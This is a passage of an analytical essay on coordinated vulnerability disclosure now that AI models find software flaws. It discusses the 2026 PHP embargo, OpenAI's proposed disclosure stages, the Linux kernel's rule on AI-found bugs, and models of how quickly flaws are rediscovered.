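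Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on volunteers. Anthropic tries to compensate by sending suggested patches and guidance, and by offering some maintainers free use of its models. Eligible projects can also join OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly searches their code. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) notes that projects can choose a fast track that delivers findings no human has reviewed, some of which may be wrong. The new deadlines do not apply to those findings, so volunteers do not have to meet a 30-day deadline because of a model's mistake.

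### Proving a finding without revealing it

When flaws stay secret for a long time, a company that claims to have found thousands of them must ask others to trust it without showing them the flaws. A researcher who waits for a patch also risks losing the credit to someone who publishes first. Hash commitments, such as those Anthropic published for some of its early findings, partly solve both problems.

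A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint in general, or to construct two different files with the same fingerprint under a good modern function.

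To use this, the finder writes a report $m$, adds a long random string $r$, and publishes only the fingerprint

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean that the finder joins $r$ and $m$ together. Once the patch is out, the finder publishes $r$ and $m$. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the result matches $c$, the finder must have had that exact report when the fingerprint appeared.

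The random string prevents an attacker from guessing the report and checking the guess against the fingerprint. If the report consisted only of a file name, a line number and one of 20 standard types of flaw, a program with 6,000 files of 1,000 lines each would allow only 120 million possible reports. An attacker could compute the fingerprint of every one in seconds and see which matched. A random string of 256 bits makes this infeasible, because the attacker would have to guess the string as well.

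A commitment shows that the finder had a document on a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or that the finder was first. A dishonest company could publish 1,000 fingerprints and later reveal only the 50 reports that turned out to be correct. An outsider would need to know how many of the rest were mistakes, so a company that wants to be believed should eventually account for every fingerprint.

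The fingerprint also does not protect users. It helps coordinated disclosure mainly by letting a finder establish a claim to credit without publishing early, which removes one motive for breaking secrecy.

### The PHP embargo

PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, so a serious flaw in it affects a great many people. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released patches for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Each has a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, and both were in central parts of the language that manage memory and handle errors.

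A developer had come across one of them in 2024 while repairing something else, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds some of the language's developers. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit the problem but found no way to do so. Each possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the team made decisions by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure".

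On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a way to exploit the old problem and reported it on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September.

The repair then became the foundation's top security priority, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. It still took until late October because it required major changes to the PHP engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Meanwhile, the participants kept the flaws under an embargo, an agreement among those who know about a weakness to keep it secret until a set date. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Wiz, Cloudflare and others used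 the time to help prepare protections.

The patches came out 71 days after Calif's report. That was within Google's 90-day deadline, but Anthropic's new 30-day limit would have passed on 10 September, before the most important repair was finished. Anthropic could have used its exception for complex repairs, and it would have been reckless not to. A short deadline may therefore work well for ordinary flaws but repeatedly require exceptions for the most dangerous ones.

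Work on the repair stalled for two years, then progressed over 71 busy days. The PHP Foundation attributes the change to reports that made the full danger clear, and to funding that let several people work on the repair full time. The case therefore supports working demonstrations and paid staff more clearly than it supports outside pressure through deadlines.

The embargo broke down on the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the participants had planned to publish, when the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. A forum user later said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others who were trying to build their own exploits, according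 to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation brought the release forward by one day but could not publish immediately because the patches were still being prepared for distribution.

Early on 21 October, before the official announcement, the security company Chainguard released software containing the patch. It had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the patch while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

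Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the company's early release by pointing to reports of exploits. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the official patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If so, someone outside the embargo may have known about a flaw even before the leak, and Lorenc was right to worry about delay. Still, the early release protected only Chainguard's customers and left everyone else worse off. Broadcom, another supplier, held its versions until the official release and then published them in less than an hour.

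This is the unilateralist's curse again, since any one participant can end the secrecy for all. If each organisation has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking or publishing early, an embargo with ten members has about a 10 percent chance of failing, and one with 40 members has about a 33 percent chance. The real chances are unknown and would grow with the length of the embargo, but every extra participant adds some risk.

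On the chaotic final day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, some before the patches were ready. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as a model of cooperation in some ways, but one that broke down at the critical moment. That seems fair, but the secrecy had lasted ten weeks, and the leak came only a day before the patches. If Calif had published everything in August, website owners would have had to either go offline or run software with a known critical flaw for more than two months.

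### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI used the experience to propose a process for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the process starts. A small group of maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirms the flaw, assesses the harm it could do, and writes and tests a patch. The group also has the best available models look for ways around the patch and for similar flaws nearby. This is a good use of research agents, because an incomplete patch shows attackers where to look without stopping them.

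In the second stage, some affected organisations get early notice. A company that distributes the software might adapt the patch for older versions, while a security firm writes filters to block attacks on websites whose owners haven't yet installed the patch.

The group brings in governments at the third stage. For PHP, this stage included the US cybersecurity agency CISA, White House offices and international partners. Governments can warn hospitals and power companies, but some also collect software flaws for espionage. Telling them early may therefore create a risk that telling a filter company does not.

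Once the patch and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers start the fourth stage by telling more distributors, service providers and operators about the weakness. The fifth stage begins when the patch comes out. The participants publish guidance and continue helping operators install the patch. The PHP team, for instance, supplied fixes for three older versions that it no longer regularly updates.

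OpenAI proposes three tests for who learns of a weakness early: what role the organisation has in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. An organisation that passes would still receive only the details it needs. One participant may need only the signs of an attack that would appear in its network records, while another needs a working exploit to test its defences. Limiting the details this way should reduce the damage from a leak, but OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

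That warning is in some tension with Google's practice of announcing each report within a week. OpenAI mainly means flaws that affect large parts of the internet, and Google's announcements contain very little detail, so both could be right about the cases they have in mind. Yet the PHP leak began with little more than two catalogue numbers. For a flaw of that size, early public notice looks dangerous unless the patch is nearly ready.

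Under OpenAI's proposal, participants reconsider the schedule if attackers start using the flaw, if information leaks, if a public code change reveals the flaw, or if slow repair work is increasing the risk to users. This would not have prevented the PHP leak, but it might have helped if every participant had agreed beforehand on who could order an early release and had kept a tested package ready for the final week.

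OpenAI has left several questions open, including how long the secrecy should last and what to do about software that no longer gets updates. It also asks whether operators who have lost administrative access to their own systems should be allowed to use a vulnerability to get in and patch them.

### Who gets the early warning

Any embargo with selected participants creates an inequality. A large hosting company may have a week to protect its servers, while a small competitor learns about the flaw at the same moment as the attackers. This gives customers a reason to move to the larger company, which then becomes even harder to leave out of the next embargo. Early access also clearly has commercial value. Broadcom, which had respected the embargo, published an article about its quick PHP release the next day, under a headline advertising software "in under 60 minutes".

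Google Project Zero usually refuses requests to share its reports with third parties, even when the flaw affects them. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and "inconsistent criteria for inclusion". Its public announcements are fairer in one respect, because small companies learn that a report exists as soon as large ones do, though none of them learn enough to prepare a specific defence.

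OpenAI replies that the same tests should apply to comparable organisations and that the maintainers, not OpenAI, make the final decision. There is also a good practical reason to tell some large companies first. A firm that filters traffic for thousands of small websites can protect them all with one rule, even if their owners know nothing about the flaw. Giving each owner the details would take much longer and almost guarantee a leak.

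This is a convincing reason to include companies that protect other people's systems, but a weaker one for including companies that would mainly protect themselves. The test for handling sensitive information may also favour large firms, since a small distributor with a part-time security team will find it harder to prove that it can keep a secret. Maintainers could make the choice easier to check by publishing, after each release, a list of who received early notice, when and why. By then, the list would be of little use to attackers, and a company that had been left out could see whether a comparable competitor had been included.

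## The case for open publication and wide access

If only selected companies are told about a flaw at first, later publication would come too late to protect a small company that had been left out. People who favour open publication would rather tell everyone at once. They argue that users have a right to know when they are at risk, that makers repair flaws faster once the flaws are public, and that telling only selected companies gives those companies a privilege others lack. Many of them also want the best AI research agents to be available to everyone who maintains software, because without them a small project may be unable to find the flaws it needs to fix.

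### Schneier's argument for full disclosure

Bruce Schneier made the case for open publication in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), his answer to Scott Culp's complaint about published exploits. He pictured the danger from a flaw as a line on a graph. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw, and it grows as people discover it and pass it on. It jumps when someone writes an exploit that unskilled attackers can run. It falls when a patch comes out, though never to zero, because many people don't install it. He called the area under this line the "window of exposure". Both sides of the debate want to make this area as small as possible, but secrecy is meant to keep the line low, while supporters of publication hope to shorten it.

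In a simplified version, a secret flaw poses a danger of $d_s$ per day until a patch arrives after $T_s$ days, and a published flaw poses a danger of $d_p$ per day for $T_p$ days. Publishing is then the safer choice if

$$d_p T_p < d_s T_s$$

Suppose an unrepaired flaw poses one unit of danger per day if it is kept secret and ten if it is published, but publication cuts the repair time from 90 days to seven. Publication then reduces the total danger from 90 units to 70. If the repair takes 30 days despite the publicity, the total rises to 300. But if many attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy might only halve the daily danger, to five units. Ninety days of secrecy would then total 450 units, and publication would be better even with the 30-day repair.

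Schneier expected publicity to speed up repairs because a flaw mostly harms the maker's customers, so the maker has little reason to hurry until the flaw becomes embarrassing. In 2007 he described how companies had ignored private reports, dismissed public warnings without details as "theoretical", and started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. He approved of giving makers a head start, but warned that this "remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat". Google Project Zero's record fits that view well, since makers knew the team would carry out its threat and it rarely had to do so.

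The right to know matters most to someone deciding what to buy or use. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but kept the details to himself because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the attack theoretical. A company considering the system could not check for itself, so it had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (Schneier, 2004) makes a similar point about telephone companies, whose public network outage reports let customers compare them.

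Even so, Schneier wanted finders to give the maker a few weeks' notice before publishing, and then to keep to the date. He thought it irresponsible to distribute exploits that anyone could use, and he opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

### When anyone can run the same search

Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that the person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it. AI research agents strengthen this argument because someone else can direct the same model at the same code. An embargo then keeps the flaw from users and most defenders, but not from an attacker who runs the same search.

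On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked other maintainers whether there was still any point in an embargo on flaws found with language models (Stanley, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Willy Tarreau (2026), a long-standing Linux maintainer, replied that "embargoes now play against security". He argued that while maintainers wait, users remain exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. By 20 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle could point to the Linux kernel and three makers of internet name servers that seemed to agree.

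Some security researchers consider the 90-day deadline obsolete. They say it was reasonable when few people could find a given flaw and attackers needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. They now want software makers to start fixing a critical flaw as soon as it is reported, finders to push for the shortest possible deadline, and users to install the patch within hours.

Stanley also had practical reasons for going public. His projects were getting so many reports that trying to manage them all privately led to accidental leaks. Developers were putting secret details into public AI services for help writing patches. If the reports were public, many more people could help.

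Stanley's colleagues replied that some AI companies promise not to train on business customers' data, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than a 90-day embargo. They also thought that a flaw isn't necessarily easy to find just because a model found it, since the search takes time and money. He kept the embargoes but continued to urge colleagues to use them only when necessary.

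A better objection is that models differ in what they can find. Older and newer Claude models, for example, performed very differently on known logic bugs. Tarreau thinks a determined attacker can make up for a small model by running it repeatedly. That may be true of many flaws, but a flaw that only a restricted model can find probably stays secret until attackers get a comparable model. The argument against embargoes is therefore much stronger for flaws found with models that anyone can use.

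### New rules for AI-found flaws

The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has gone furthest toward open publication. On 6 May the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public, at least if the finder had used "more or less standard AI tools". Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed almost completely, but wanted an exception for the rare person whose own skill had led the model to something others were unlikely to find.

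The project accepted changes to its guidance on 12 May, and the published rule has no such exception. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". They should not publish a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, but should tell the maintainers that one is available. An older version of the documentation already allowed public reports of flaws that were trivial to discover, for instance with a widely available scanning tool, and the project now in effect treats an AI model as another such tool.

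During the debate, Joshua Peisach objected that publishing a flaw draws attention to it, even if anyone could already have found it. Tarreau replied that duplicate reports showed others were already finding these bugs, and that criminals were probably using some of them. Withholding the reproducer would still slow unskilled attackers, who in his view do the most damage.

That last protection is weaker than it would have been in 2001. A capable agent can often write an exploit from a good description of the flaw, so an unskilled attacker may no longer need one written by someone else. The kernel's rule makes most sense for bugs that attackers probably already have, and is risky for the others.

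According to ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), the maintainers of BIND, widely used software that translates website names into network addresses, still write patches in private and release them together with the news of the flaw. They now also publish tests that reproduce the flaw at that point, because they think attackers could mostly get these from a language model anyway. Waiting for the patch before announcing the flaw seems better when a patch is close. It protects users if the flaw is still secret, and if it is not, they hear about it only slightly later.

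Immediate publication would also make many false alarms public. According to *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), under 10 percent of reports for BIND and about 5 percent for PowerDNS, another name server, were valid enough for a CVE record. Attackers would have to sort through the rest, but so would users trying to judge their own risk.

### Public repairs and constant releases

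Some developers would rather not announce a flaw until the fix is available. Tarreau says he now removes unneeded details from the description of a change, adds the change to the public code and issues a release. Simon Kelley, who maintains dnsmasq, a small network program common in home routers, likewise says long embargoes "seem kind of pointless". He explained in dnsmasq's *Security* (2026) that coordinating an embargo and adapting patches for old versions takes a huge amount of work. He would rather put the fixes for most bugs into the next release and publish it quickly.

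This means more updates. BIND's developers used to limit themselves informally to one security release a quarter, and now expect to release security fixes every month. Špaček and colleagues warned operators that they might have to upgrade name servers every two weeks. Demi Marie Obenour, another participant in the discussion that Stanley started, wondered whether some projects would stop issuing releases and tell everyone to run the latest development code. Tarreau thought this "brings more problems than solutions". Without a separate stable version, any risky change could break users' systems, so developers have to be so careful that they may never make changes the software needs.

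Another participant pointed out to Tarreau that when a security problem is repaired quietly, companies that build products from open-source code may not realise the change is a security fix, and so may not hurry to adopt it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, replied that future European reporting requirements would give them a list to follow. Until then, an attacker who has an agent check every change may know more about which ones fix security problems than a busy product maker does.

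In May, a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag showed how this can go wrong. Hyunwoo Kim had shared a patch publicly while only a closed group knew how serious the problem was. An outsider noticed the patch, worked out what it meant and published the details. Kim and the Linux distributors then agreed to release everything, although no distributor had a patched version ready. Microsoft saw limited attacks within a day. The early disclosure let careful administrators switch off the affected parts of the system, but it also gave attackers the details before most users had a simple way to protect themselves.

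### Who gets the models and the repairs

Publishing flaws does little for a project that cannot look for them. Large organisations in programmes such as Glasswing could search their software with the strongest models months before most small projects could. Tarreau argues that the extra speed of a bigger model matters only to defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a slow search may be enough.

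A calculation with invented numbers supports part of this. A program has 20 flaws. Defenders search first and repair what they find, then an attacker searches for the rest. If the defenders find each flaw with probability $d$ and the attacker finds each with probability $a$, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw is

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - a(1-d)\bigr)^{20}$$

If the attacker and the defenders both use a weak model that finds each flaw 10 percent of the time, the attacker succeeds 85 percent of the time. Giving only the defenders a strong model that finds each flaw 90 percent of the time cuts the attacker's success rate to 18 percent. If the attacker gets the strong model too, the rate returns to 85 percent. If only the attacker has it, the attack almost certainly succeeds.

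The formula assumes that the two searches miss flaws independently. People using the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws, so a wide release would be less harmful than these figures suggest. Still, the calculation supports including small projects among the approved defenders much more strongly than giving the model to everyone at once.

Repairs can be as hard to get as models. Karan Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, published by the British open-technology group OpenUK, describes a growing business of fixing open-source flaws in private. In June, Chainguard launched Athena, a coalition whose members submit flaws before publication and receive repaired software ahead of the public. Lightwell, a service from IBM and Red Hat, adapts patches to the older versions that large companies still run. It initially limited its top tier to founding partners, according to Infosecurity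 Magazine.

Saini accepts that the companies' reasoning is "not obviously wrong", since attackers can quickly turn a public patch into an exploit. But "those able to pay are served first", although everyone depends on the software. Red Hat promises to offer its repairs to the original projects. To see whether such promises work, Saini wants to know how long the public waits after paying members get a repair, and what share of the findings ever leads to a public repair. No company publishes either figure. In the PHP case, Chainguard's customers were only hours ahead of the public, but that was an emergency with the whole industry watching.

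The complaint about models has weakened somewhat since the summer, because OpenAI and Anthropic now subsidise help for small projects and anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3. The complaint about repairs is harder to answer, because members pay partly to get them early. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, also wants the public to have data on the security experiments that AI companies run on open-source projects.

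### People who cannot act on the news

Publication helps only people who can act on the information. The owner of a home router probably doesn't know that it contains dnsmasq, and has to wait for the manufacturer to adopt Kelley's fix. Hospitals and factories may run machines that they cannot switch off or update without long preparation. Even a well-staffed company has to choose which reports to read. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025.

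The argument is weakest when no repair exists. In the simplified formula, $T_p$ then has no end, and publication can be justified only if users can protect themselves by other means or attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Calif found the PHP exploit with an AI model, so a rule like the kernel's would have made the flaw public ten weeks before the patches. OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, as Tarreau would predict, but that does not make ten weeks of public exposure look wise.

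The desktop software project GNOME (2026) calls the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and says it is also unkind to maintainers, who may feel they have to drop everything for an urgent repair. The kernel has many paid developers, but a volunteer might respond to that pressure by quitting the project.

### How much shorter deadlines concede

GNOME nevertheless cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August. Its maintainers usually fixed a problem within one to three weeks or never fixed it, so the rest of the 90 days was mostly wasted. Publication also sometimes led people who did not normally work on the program to try to fix it. This is modest evidence that publicity leads to repairs, in this case more by recruiting help than by embarrassing anyone.

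Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws is also 30 days, close to the few weeks that Schneier recommended in 2001. The kernel's developers set tighter limits. If a flaw is not yet public, they normally delay a finished patch for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. These policies reflect two of the main arguments for openness, that long secrecy protects users poorly and that makers need a deadline. Except for the kernel's rule on AI-found bugs, they still give the maker the first chance to act.

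Cisco, which makes network equipment, is going against the move towards openness. It will stop issuing separate notices for some lower-risk flaws that it finds itself, and will instead publish general information about the releases that contain the patches. This lets customers concentrate on urgent problems, but they must trust Cisco's judgment of what is urgent. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure that early publicity puts on makers, but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when its competitors' products look unsafe.

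The kernel's rule may change. Peisach asked whether it could be temporary, and Tarreau said the developers regularly revise their guidance as circumstances change. By 9 November, Torvalds saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. Fewer reports would make the private list manageable again and remove much of the practical reason for handling them in public, though the worry that an attacker with the same model already has the flaw would remain.

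## How long a discovered weakness stays secret

The seriousness of that worry depends on how often someone else independently finds the same weakness, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, a maintainer can spend months on a careful repair with little danger, and keeping the best models from the public works well because few people could find the same flaws without them. If it is common, a long embargo mainly keeps the news from users, and defenders who don't search leave the flaws for attackers to find. The rate of rediscovery also affects whether anyone should look for flaws at all.

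### When finding flaws adds risk

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) makes the best-known argument that searching for flaws can do more harm than good. Rescorla, a security researcher, imagined someone who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If they report it, the software's maker releases a patch and an announcement. Many users install patches late or never, so attackers who learn of the flaw from the announcement break into their machines. Let $C_{pub}$ be the harm from these public attacks.

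If the finder says nothing and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no damage. If an attacker does find it, there is a period of secret attacks, costing $C_{priv}$, and then the flaw comes to light and the public attacks happen anyway. With $p_r$ as the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery is above 50 percent. If that chance is 5.7 percent, the secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as the public ones for reporting to help. Rescorla also assumed that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker, which makes reporting look better than it is.

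He then checked whether searching was using up the supply of flaws. He used a US government database to work out when 1,391 flaws had entered their programs and how long people took to find them. If the supply were shrinking, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer over time. He found no significant decline in any of the four versions he examined, including Windows NT 4.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. He concluded that the supply might be practically endless, in which case anyone would be very unlikely to find a particular flaw again.

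The result of the inequality changes for software that updates itself, because public attacks then do much less damage. If secret attacks would do ten times as much damage as public ones, reporting is the less harmful choice once the chance of rediscovery passes 9 percent. Rescorla expected automatic patching to make disclosure more attractive, and added in a footnote that a maker of closed software might put the patch into a routine update and never announce the flaw. Open-source projects generally can't hide a repair this way, and agents that compare versions make it harder for closed-software makers to do so.

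Rescorla also argued that when somebody is bound to find a flaw eventually, delay has some value because damage in several years' time matters less than damage today. He calculated that, with damage discounted at 3 percent a year, reporting a flaw now is worthwhile only if an attacker finding it first would make the total damage at least 12 percent worse. He doubted that it would, partly because of a claim that secret flaws leak within about a month. That claim now looks doubtful, because the zero-days in a private collection that the research organisation RAND studied in 2017 had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, which leaves plenty of time for secret attacks.

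### What a steady rate implies

The simplest model of rediscovery gives every secret flaw the same small chance of being rediscovered each day. If the daily rate is $r$, the chance that somebody finds the flaw again within $t$ days is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Here $e^{-rt}$ is the chance that the flaw stays secret for all $t$ days. Rescorla used the same formula.

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. In *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. The table converts both rates to shorter periods. It also includes the rate from Rescorla's pooled data, which he considered too high, and a hypothetical case in which half of all flaws are rediscovered within 60 days.

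| Basis | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | 1.3–1.8% | 4–5% | 15–20% |
| Rescorla's pooled data | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| Invented case, 60-day median | 29% | 65% | 98.5% |

At any of the older rates, cutting the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 would prevent at most about four in a hundred flaws from being rediscovered during the window. That seems too small a benefit to justify rushing a volunteer. In the hypothetical case, the cut would prevent rediscovery for about 35 in a hundred, provided the patch is ready by then. Anthropic's new 30-day limit therefore makes much more sense if rediscovery has become far more common since 2017.

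The rate would have to be about 72 times RAND's to reach a 60-day median. Such an increase is conceivable because the rate depends on the combined effort of everyone searching. Ten times as many searchers, each working seven times as fast, would nearly be enough, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Why the older estimates disagree

The 2017 studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND started with a private collection of working exploits and checked how many of the underlying flaws had become publicly known. It could not count rediscoveries that were kept secret, for example by a foreign intelligence agency, so the true rate of rediscovery may have been higher. Skilled people had chosen the flaws in this collection for attacks, and presumably preferred ones that others would miss. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws reported to the makers of popular software, where many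 people search the same code for flaws to earn rewards.

In their joint conference talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon warned that the length of time studied can also significantly change the rediscovery percentage. A yearly figure converts directly into a 90-day figure only if the rate of rediscovery is constant. If most rediscoveries happen soon after the first discovery, the 90-day figures in the table are too low.

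Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group* (2017) that the average shelf life of a zero-day was closer to one year, ranging from a month to three years. His figures suggest that RAND's long-lived collection was not typical of the whole market, though they don't directly measure rediscovery, since an exploit can also stop working when developers happen to rewrite the code.

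RAND's estimate attracted attention because intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a US government review acting in good faith would seldom vote to reveal them. A low rediscovery rate makes secrecy less risky for both a spy agency and a maintainer working on a repair, although only the maintainer intends to remove the danger.

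### When searchers find the same things

Rescorla's calculation also assumed that people find flaws in random order. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that "hasn't received enough study".

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, later supported Simon's side. It went unnoticed for years, and then Neel Mehta of Google and another team found it within a few days of each other. If the chance of rediscovery were a steady 20 percent a year, the chance of a second discovery within three days of the first would be about 0.2 percent. One such case could be luck, but it would also be expected if something prompted several people to examine the same code at once.

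AI models give people many more chances to find the same weakness independently, partly because models from different companies learn from much of the same public material. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the Linux kernel's documentation says that AI-found bugs reach its developers from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". When a better model comes out, everyone with access can use it to search old code in the same week, so rediscoveries should come in bursts.

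In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much flaws differ in how easily AI models rediscover them. They work for AISLE, a security company whose AI tool had found 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects. In July, they gave ten cheap models the old code and checked whether each model found the same flaws. An automatic judge gave credit only if a model identified the same code, cause, means of attack and harm.

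The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts. When the models could first prepare a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Most of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one.

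Simecek and colleagues told the models which one to seven files to examine, and an AI tool had already found every flaw on the list. The 68 percent success rate therefore greatly overestimates how often an attacker would find a random flaw in a whole program. The spread between easy and hard flaws is more informative, because it shows why one rate for all of them can mislead.

Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, with a 50 percent chance of rediscovery within 10 days, and half are hard, taking 1,000 days to reach the same chance. Other people will then find about 53 percent of the flaws within 90 days. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed a constant rate of rediscovery would expect 22 percent to be found within 30 days. The true figure would be 45 percent, because most of the easy flaws would be found within the first month. The hard ones are unlikely to be rediscovered in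 either period. A uniform 30-day deadline would therefore be too long for many easy flaws and unnecessarily short for hard ones.

A finder could roughly tell which kind of weakness it has by running several cheap public models on the same files. In Simecek and colleagues' test, twelve attempts on all 95 flaws, shared among three models, cost only $66. If most of the models find the flaw, the finder should assume that attackers can too. If they miss it, the finder learns less, because an attacker might have a better model or more patience.

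Stronger models find flaws that others miss. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws associated with Mythos Preview. With 18 attempts each, GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the results don't fit the idea that every other model will soon find whatever one model finds.

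A larger test from November had a similar result. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched for flaws in the core of Windows, each allowed the same amount of output. The best model, Sol, found 116 distinct bugs, while the three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. Even if Sol also found every bug they did, all three missed at least 65 of Sol's bugs.

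An attacker could narrow that gap by spending more. The models had the same text limit regardless of cost, and the open model DeepSeek cost only $11 per bug.

### One firmware flaw, found twice

The clearest case in 2026 of the same flaw being found twice was in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. The flaw, which dates from April 2008, lets an attacker on the same network interfere with a machine that is starting up over that network, and possibly run code before the operating system loads.

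Google's firmware security team found an 18-year-old flaw in UEFI server firmware in May, using a review system built on the company's Gemini models, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from the code alone. Anthropic then helped to patch it, as its *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes. Both discoveries came before the flaw leaked, and the firmware project published its official notice on 22 October.

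A constant rate of discovery fits this history badly. If the rate had given the flaw a 50 percent chance of going undiscovered for 18 years, the chance of a second discovery within four months of the first would be about 1 percent. It seems much more likely that the models had just become good enough to find it.

Both companies may also have had the same reasons to examine this package. Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024. It had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project ranked it as its most urgent case of unmaintained code, which could have led anyone choosing a target for an agent to pick it.

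The case gives only limited support for disclosure windows shorter than 90 days. Even if Google found the flaw on the last day of May, a 90-day window starting then would have closed before Anthropic's model found it in September. The flaw instead stayed secret for roughly five months, which left time for a second discovery. However, an attacker could have found it in June without telling anyone. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) says that nobody had reported an attack using the flaw by early December, which is reassuring but can't rule one out.

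ThreatRoundup also reports that EDK II's maintainers now see little value in keeping such findings secret when someone else's AI can cheaply find them again. That may be right for this kind of flaw. But two of the best-equipped AI companies in the world found these flaws, so their success is weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker could have done at the same time.

### When a rumour is enough

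A weakness is much easier to rediscover with a hint. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described an example in August. After a fix for cohttp, a web library written in OCaml, became public for discussion, his website received requests testing for the same kind of flaw within about ten minutes, according to Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. Discussion normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two.

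Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code. That is plausible, but the timing could be a coincidence, since scanners constantly test public websites for common weaknesses. Counting similar requests from the days before would help rule that out.

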